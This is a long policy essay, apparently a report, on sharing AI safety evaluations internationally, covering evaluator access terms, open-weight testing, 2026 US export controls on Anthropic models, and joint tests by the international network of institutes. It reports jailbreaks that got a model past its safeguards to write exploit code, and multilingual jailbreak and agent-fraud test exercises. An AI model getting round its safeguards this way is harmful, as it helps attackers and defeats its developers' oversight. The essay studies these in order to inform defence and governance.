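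Even so, the terms have improved. A year earlier, OpenAI's sample contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. Testers can now explain what is missing from their reports, which helps readers judge how far to trust the rest.

The evaluators' funding is another weak point. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments. But Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two reasons not to upset Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but no such fund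 exists yet.

### Could the evaluators be foreign?

AI companies already let some foreign evaluators study their models. Apollo Research started in London, as did Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads its work at Anthropic. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the UK AI Security Institute among its outside testers and said that such testers had received early versions of its o3 model. Being foreign or working for a government therefore doesn't rule an evaluator out, at least when the government is a close ally.

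Evaluators from a rival country are a much harder case. The companies' main protection is the right to redact what evaluators publish. But a scientist from a Chinese state institute who spent four months at OpenAI would learn how the company trains its models, and could describe it at home without publishing anything. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, which may deter someone from taking the secrets to a competitor but can't bind a foreign government.

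Governments can also overrule the companies. In June 2026 the United States required a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the country, could use two of Anthropic's models.

States have sometimes let rivals observe sensitive things by controlling the equipment they use. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance flights over one another. The treaty fixed the resolution of the sensors and allowed the observed country to inspect the aircraft or supply its own. OpenAI's assessors work somewhat similarly, on site and with the company's devices. A foreign evaluator could do the same for a narrower task, such as running an agreed set of tests on one model, without seeing the training records.

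Domestic evaluators could also study the model and share their work abroad. A Japanese institute could send METR a list of questions about Anthropic's models and receive the answers, with a note of what Anthropic had redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already combines information from several companies. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which details could go into a joint public report. Evaluators in different countries could combine their findings in the same way, much as the United States and Russia did with their Arctic data.

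But METR could compare the companies because it had examined all of them itself. If American and Chinese evaluators each examined only their own country's companies, each side would have to trust that the other's evaluators were competent and free to report bad news. Both groups would at least need to describe their working conditions in the same way. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A sensible starting point would be AEF-1, a published standard that Transluce plans to use to document its conditions at OpenAI.

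### Models anyone can download

Scientists who want to avoid this negotiation can study open-weight models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past tests and describes most of those on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. METR also tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, on three occasions in 2025 with "no company involvement". METR, an American non-profit, could examine these models and publish the results without asking anyone in China.

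Open weights also allow something like the climate modellers' common experiments. Laboratories in ten countries can download the same file, run the same test and compare the results. They can look at the model's activations, fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat the study years later. The developer can't cut off their access if it dislikes the results.

Not every laboratory has the resources to do all of this. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, it trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious person could make it. It then asked outside experts to review the method instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations other than the major AI companies had the equipment and skills to repeat it. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. An institute in a poorer country might have a model's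 weights but still be unable to find out the worst that someone could do with them.

Open models lag behind closed ones outside AISI's cyber tests too. DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Researchers who rely on open models will therefore usually encounter a new danger after it has appeared in closed ones. This delay hardly matters for slow work, such as learning how a type of model represents what it knows, but it matters a lot for a warning about next month's cyberattacks.

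Many safety problems also depend on how a company runs its model. An open-weight model usually comes without training records or the monitoring systems that a company like OpenAI builds around its own models. Researchers might use an open model to develop a good method for detecting deception, but they can't assume the method will work on GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone with access to Astra's internals has to test it on that model and share the results with them.

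## What changes when governments treat AI as a national-security matter

A government may forbid a safety researcher to share anything with foreigners. Governments do this more readily under a *national-security framing*, in which they treat a model or finding chiefly as an asset or threat to one state and let security agencies decide who may see it. A company that learns of a flaw in its model wants to fix it, but an intelligence agency may also ask which countries know about the flaw and whether its own spies could use it.

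### Preventing harm and protecting a lead

Suppose American testers learn that a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. They might withhold the details to prevent harm, because anyone who had them, American or foreign, could cause a blackout. Or they might withhold them to protect a lead, because the United States would no longer be the only country with such a tool. Officials often give both reasons in the same breath, but the two aims favour different recipients:

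| Who wants the finding | If the aim is to prevent harm | If the aim is to protect a lead |
|---|---|---|
| An ally's safety testers | Share, if they can keep a secret and help fix the problem | Perhaps withhold, since an ally can also be a competitor |
| A careless company at home | Withhold | Share, if it helps the country's industry |
| A foreign firm whose software has the flaw | Share what it needs for a repair | Delay, or withhold |
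| A rival's safety testers | Share a little, such as how to keep terrorists from using the model | Withhold |

A government that wants to prevent harm asks whether the recipient would misuse the finding or let it be stolen, while one that wants to protect a lead asks mainly which country the recipient works for. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a government's aim from who it shares findings with, even when its explanations are vague. This inference can be wrong, because a government that cares only about harm may still turn away a trustworthy ally to limit the number of people who could leak.

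In 2026 the United States restricted several American models, and its officials gave reasons of both kinds.

### From a private preview to an executive order

The first restriction that year was Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic limited access to prevent harm, but access still followed national lines at first. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that only American organisations could join. Anthropic later announced places for 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

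On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies a formal part in such decisions. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, determines which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies assess this with a classified benchmark. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

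The order doesn't mention allied governments or foreign safety institutes. It allows agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't specify whether any of them may be foreign. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in American policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It also notes that the government would collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats on its own computers, where hackers might look for them.

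Outsiders can't run a classified benchmark, just as they can't run other private tests. If the NSA uses one to decide that a model is dangerous, a Japanese institute can't check the result or find out whether a Japanese model would pass.

### The June ban

A week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to chosen partners for defensive work. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department put both under export controls. Its letter required a licence for any transfer abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called this the first export control to target specific AI models.

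The executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing under its own framework, but the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to impose a ban that covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons come mostly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)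 described a fear that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse such models.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code.

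If Anthropic is right, the marginal harm of this jailbreak was close to zero, and the ban kept nothing from China that China didn't already have. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account warrants some caution. The government may also have worried more about what somebody else would find next than about what the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and officials feared that users could get past the safeguards to its full hacking ability (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

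The terms of the ban do not fit the aim of preventing harm very well. On paper, an American criminal could go on using Fable 5, while a tester at AISI, which had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch, would need a licence. The reason may be legal rather than strategic. Export controls are rules about foreigners, and the department may have used them because they were the power it had to stop something quickly.

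#### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, sought an exemption from the ban at the G7 summit in France a few days later. The public knows the American answer only from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources. Koopman relayed a Telegraph report that there was "zero chance" of an exemption and that officials were more likely to relax the ban for everybody than for Britain alone. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) also reported a refusal. According to *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026), an official told the New York Post that an exemption for another country would be "completely illogical" and that America was protecting its technology.

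The White House was more diplomatic, describing an open line of communication with allies in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. G7 representatives were meanwhile talking with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about access for "trusted partners".

Starmer had asked for access for British citizens and companies in general. The official's remark about protecting American technology sounds like a wish to protect a lead, but a government worried only about harm might well have refused too, since some of those users could be criminals. The refusal doesn't show how the United States would have answered a request to give access only to safety testers.

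The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a more telling case because its job is defence. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA lost access, while the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept theirs to the earlier preview. By then Anthropic had given the preview to about 200 organisations. Constantin, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting, concluded that access depended on the export rule rather than merit.

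#### Access returns

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to Reuters. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

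This sequence suggests that preventing harm was a large part of the aim. The company fixed the reported problem and the government let foreigners back in, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had mainly wanted to keep the model from them. However, foreign defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than American ones. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July the European Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through talks with Anthropic, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commerce Department can also withdraw access again, and Lutnick might decide that a later model lacks the "alignment" with American interests that he wrote the government had spent the two weeks ensuring in Fable, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

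Anthropic had closer ties to its own government after the dispute. It promised American agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, its threat reports before publication, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no matching promises to allied governments.

It also proposed something that other countries could use, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four criteria:

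- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

All four criteria concern harm, regardless of the nationality of the person asking. Two governments that distrust each other could agree on such a scale before the next emergency, so that any dispute would at least be about the same criteria. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion, and officials could have asked their own testers to check that score before banning anything.

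### The dispute over British testing

In September the United States restricted safety testers' access to new models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to AISI. Two weeks later Politico reported what probably explains why. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

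Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House didn't reply to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment. But Anthropic had announced that its Mythos 5.1 model was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

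A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave the explanation "Because they're American companies". The first reason is about preventing harm, but it puts American systems first. It is a good reason to delay a public release, but a less convincing one to keep a model from British testers, who would endanger American systems only if they leaked it or if Britain used it to spy on the United States.

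Making British testers wait can also leave American systems less safe. Suppose American and British testers would each miss a serious flaw in a model 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both teams miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the teams use similar methods and would overlook some of the same flaws. But if the British start only after the Americans have finished, the developer has less time before release to fix what the British find.

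On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters repeated the report but had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted at least a month if Anthropic was already following the White House's wishes on 9 September. AISI's December study of hacking by OpenAI's models used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better evidence that British testers regained access than the Telegraph's report is.

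Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand models. British law could change that for companies that operate in Britain, but it couldn't stop the American government from forbidding them to comply. To test American models before release, AISI therefore needs the companies' goodwill and the American government's tolerance. It briefly lost that government's tolerance in the autumn of 2026.

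### Secret rules and published ones

The official who spoke to Politico described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. Outsiders can't check this, because the administration has not published the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. An official said in August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it bars developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

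There are decent reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret, such as the hacking tasks in the benchmark, but they don't apply to the rule on who may receive a model. Criminals would learn nothing useful from knowing that Britain must wait 30 days, while AISI could plan its staff and computing power around the delay. AISI and a French institute would also need to know whether they will get a new American model in the same month before they could arrange to test it together.

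China has acted more publicly. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

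These exemptions let foreign scientists keep much of what they now get from China, including access to Chinese papers and to models whose weights are already public. But the exemptions protect open exchange better than restricted sharing. A Chinese scientist who has found a dangerous weakness in a model may want to tell only one trusted colleague in Singapore. If the method is on the list, the scientist might need a licence to send it, because it isn't public. The rules could therefore hinder the safer way to share hazardous findings, though the final version may deal with this.

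### The case for national control

Governments have better arguments for restricting models than the clumsy June ban might suggest. One is that allies leak secrets, and the American government can't inspect a foreign institute's computers or prosecute its staff as easily as it can at home. The United States took this view of nuclear secrets in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act stopped it from sharing them even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb.

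Rivals may also learn from published research, without stealing anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that China was about six months behind at the frontier of AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If a British report described a new elicitation method, Chinese developers might use it to catch up sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also showed that if a race is close, knowing where each side stands can tempt both to cut corners on safety.

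The United States is also accountable for what American companies sell. If criminals used Fable 5 to shut down a Spanish hospital, Spain would expect the US government to act, because the US can order Anthropic to withdraw the model and Spain can only block it within its own borders. A government with that responsibility has a fair claim to see the model first and make the final decision on its release. Anthropic accepted part of this argument even while protesting the ban. It wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

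These arguments justify an American head start and strict security conditions for foreign testers, but they justify little more when the tester is a close ally. With structured access, AISI would have no copy of the weights to lose, and a test report would do little to help Britain overtake the United States. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Leicht meant that Washington could safely ignore its allies' objections, but the same lead is also a reason for it to feel secure about sharing with them.

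### What other countries need to know

Most of the people at risk from an American model are not American. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a criminal can use such a model to attack a bank in any country. That country's government needs to know what the model can do, preferably before criminals find out.

An American head start can make matters worse for everyone else. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, and American agencies learn of it first and arrange a repair. Once the program's maker publishes the repaired version, skilled attackers can compare it with the old one to find the flaw. Countries that had no warning then have to rush to install the update, which American agencies will have installed weeks earlier. A 30-day wait for the American review would also use up between a seventh and a quarter of the 4 to 7 months that foreign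 defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

Kerry bases a different argument on his experience running the Commerce Department in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme didn't apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere, and European governments began to look for alternatives to American technology. Kerry thinks the June ban had a similar effect because it "brands allies as adversaries". He wants the administration to review even the most advanced models with allies, through the international network of safety institutes.

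The damage so far is hard to measure. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects to build national AI systems in 46 countries, but many of them must have begun before the ban. In the last week of June, while the ban was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain if governments look beyond American suppliers, told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Leicht expected some governments to keep Chinese open-source models as a back-up.

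If governments pay for their own models to avoid depending on Washington, safety researchers will have more models to test and will need permission from more governments. Each of those countries will also have a lead to protect, at least over its neighbours. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help to design the controls, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Such joint design would be easier to arrange while only a few countries have models worth restricting.

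## What the international network of AI institutes shares

Kerry wanted the United States to review new models with its allies through the International Network. Among governments' AI safety initiatives, the Network most resembles an intergovernmental research programme like WCRP. Its members have tested models together three times and written a guide to testing, but nearly all the material they have used in public was already open to anyone.

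### Ten members and a vague promise

Government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. It grew out of a statement that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany also signed the statement but were not in the group that launched the Network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that, after the summit, the United States named Kenya as the final member for the time being.

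The members promised to share their work only "as appropriate". Shortly before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised them to identify which kinds of information to share. They still hadn't agreed by February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what to share as an open question. It also said the problem is probably smaller for harmless subjects such as public benchmarks.

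In December 2025 the members removed "Safety" from the Network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British AI minister described the Network's mission as building trust in AI. By contrast, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A member with those aims has good reason to share testing methods that it wants others to adopt, but less reason to share what it knows about its own companies' models.

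### Three joint tests

#### School arithmetic, 2024

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public sets of questions covering school arithmetic, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the exercise a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same results, and knew the questions were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

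On the arithmetic questions, the Singaporean team at first scored the model at 89.9% and the American team scored it at 96.4%, with a margin of error of only half a point. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On reading comprehension, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer on the wording, and scored 82.7. Anyone who used these figures to compare two countries' models could mistake a nine-point gap caused by the effort put into the instructions for a difference in ability.

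If the questions had been about nerve agents and Singapore's institute had been unable to show anyone its transcripts, the institutes might never have learned that a software setting caused the gap of more than six points between the two scores.

#### Ten languages, 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Union, but none from the United States.

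The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The 699 prompts came from public collections and covered privacy, plagiarism, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Institutes translated them into as many as nine other languages, Singapore ran the tests, and people who knew each language judged the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker than in English, though within about 10 to 15%, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

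The jailbreak prompts were the most hazardous part of the exercise, but the institutes had adapted them from a set Meta had already published, so using them added almost no harm. The lessons were again about method, namely that literal translations made poor tests and that people still needed to check an AI judge's work.

#### Agents, July 2025

The same participants then tested *agents*, AI systems that plan and use tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information. This strand included the only closed model that the Network has listed as a test subject in these exercises, identified only as "Model A". *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to steal money could not take real money.

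The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open model passed about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise reached about 99%. The lower pass rates don't measure only unsafe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human judges on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

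The British, European and Australian teams ran a separate strand on hacking. They gave two open models 119 public exercises and varied the settings to see which ones changed the score. The American institute was not a listed participant, but the teams used software it had published for one set of exercises. Open exchange works the same way in climate science, where people can use a centre's data without having any contact with its staff.

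Most settings made little difference. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that stronger models might behave differently, and they have. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the 2.5-million-token limit.

The published accounts also contradict each other on one point. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The British summary reverses the two models. Readers can catch this small slip because the full report is public.

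### The Seoul guide

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers.

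Much of the guide is ordinary good science. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to measure, grade every model by the same criteria, keep full records and check AI graders against people. They may give models different instructions if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The guide also covers elicitation and warns against improving the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it recommends tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and reserving the rest for the final score. For a set of 100 questions, that might leave 25, on which a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The members note that a large set doesn't need such a split.

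The guide leaves out most of the tests a government could use to find out whether a model is dangerous. It doesn't cover agents, specialist assessments, attempts to break safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do otherwise. It also excludes how to build a test and interpret the results.

The members say they limited the guide to automated tests because new evaluators will probably begin with those, and that they may cover the other subjects later. They don't mention information hazards. The guide directs readers to published advice on testing agents and running uplift studies, so the members evidently don't consider those methods too dangerous to describe. But they haven't yet agreed on them, and an institute that wants to compare its biological tests with a partner's will get little help from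 the guide.

Canada published the most direct answer to what evaluators should share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for weapons and hacking datasets, jailbreak methods, and test questions that developers might train on. An evaluator who withholds a dataset should still explain how its makers built and checked it. The paper suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to the model's developer or to members of the Network. This is one member's proposal rather than an agreed procedure.

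### Danger, money or company secrets

The members' published tests fall into a pattern. The table sets the joint exercises beside tests that two members ran in parallel in 2024.

| | Harmless or already public tasks | Sensitive biology or hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Arithmetic, ten languages, hacking exercises | No published joint test |
| Closed models | Fraud and data leaks, with the model's name withheld | American and British institutes only |

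MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including for biological and cyber capabilities. They shared results two days before the Network's launch, where the ten members discussed a model's performance on arithmetic.

The Network's members said they chose their tasks to learn how to test together, and harmless questions are good enough for that. Their choice therefore doesn't show that the Network avoids findings because they are dangerous. Their silence about sensitive work is also weak evidence of whether they share it, because institutes that exchanged such findings securely would be unlikely to announce it.

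There are also more ordinary explanations for the limits on what the institutes share. Thurnherr noted in 2025 that the British and American institutes had limited capacity and also had to keep the companies' trust. A week after the network's launch, Hersey (2024) pointed to doubts about the American institute's future and an apparent British retreat from requiring developers to submit models for testing, in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. The language exercise relied on one run per language and a small pool of judges, which suggests a shortage of staff and time more than a fear of leaks.

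These explanations predict different gaps in what the Network shares. If company secrets were the only obstacle, the Network could run sensitive biology tests on open-weight models, since nobody needs a company's permission to study those, but it has published no such test. If danger were the only obstacle, members would share harmless facts about models. But Vij and colleagues named the two models in the language exercise and concealed which one got which score. Anyone with suitable computers could find out by downloading the models and running the public prompts, so the anonymity doesn't prevent attacks. It was probably a courtesy to the developers.

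Small budgets explain why the tests are small better than they explain why the topics are harmless. Running 699 questions about pathogens takes about as much computing power as running 699 about plagiarism. However, the pathogen questions have to be written by biologists and stored on secure computers, which some members may not have.

AISI also announced publicly, despite the danger, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network. It could do that alone because OpenAI had given it early access, the kind of access that the White House had reportedly interrupted in the autumn. Even if Kenya's institute received AISI's transcripts under perfect security, it would still have no unreleased model to test. Information hazards probably account for the missing biology tests, but company and government control over access seems to be the larger obstacle to joint work on the newest models.

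### Reviews of published evidence

Scientists can pool some of what they know without exchanging secrets by reviewing published work, as the IPCC does. There are now two international reviews of this kind for AI.

The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The writers had full control of the content. Under the project's rules, they can record dissenting views where experts still disagree (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024).

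The other review comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive one in 2027. The panel covers health, farming, jobs and children's rights as well as safety, while the Bletchley report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it would be if they had separate leaders. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the UN panel has not shown how it secures its independence.

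Both reviews describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose bad policies if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. It warns that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that most countries depend on systems they can't inspect. Governments without their own institutes can use all of these findings.

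Reviewers can weigh only the evidence they can read. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that rigorous reviewers rely on peer-reviewed research, which excludes the most current information that companies hold. The Bletchley report notes that developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. For example, reviewers can repeat METR's conclusion that Anthropic is developing AI faster, but they can't judge the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

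Secrecy can also bias a review. Suppose institutes run 20 tests, five of which reveal a serious danger, and publish all 15 reassuring results but only one of the alarming ones. Reviewers then see one alarming result in 16, or about 6%, when the true figure is 25%. They could allow for this if institutes published how many results they withheld, and an attacker would learn very little from that number.

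### Talking with China

China does not belong to the International Network, and Australia ran the independent check on the Mandarin part of the members' language test. But the UN panel includes two scientists from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and two from the United States. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, describes the panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline that all countries can use.

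Chinese and Western scientists also meet unofficially. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

A larger group met in Singapore in April 2025, including researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, American universities and AI companies. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It describes some work, such as risk-management standards and ways to verify claims, as giving rivals little competitive advantage over one another. Bucknall and colleagues judged largely the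 same areas safest for rivals to share.

The participants agreed on goals and research questions without having to share dangerous findings. Applying the red lines would be harder, because American and Chinese scientists would have to compare test results to decide, for example, whether a model can carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own. Both could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it themselves, but the Chinese scientists would have to rely on what AISI and OpenAI chose to publish about GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

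## Restricted sharing in biosecurity

When AI testers publish a result but withhold the transcripts, foreign scientists have to take much of it on trust. In 2011 an American advisory board similarly wanted to publish the conclusions of two bird flu papers but share the methods only with researchers who needed them. The plan collapsed in about four months, largely because nobody could work out how to deliver the methods to those researchers. Biologists have since made a smaller version of the plan work.

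### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists were unsure whether it ever could. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to study the question, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo.

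Both groups produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier's group worked with H5N1 itself, and Kawaoka's with a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. This was an important warning that H5N1 might evolve the same ability in nature. The papers were also an information hazard, because they explained how to make the viruses.

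The question of what to publish went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal power to stop the papers or require changes.

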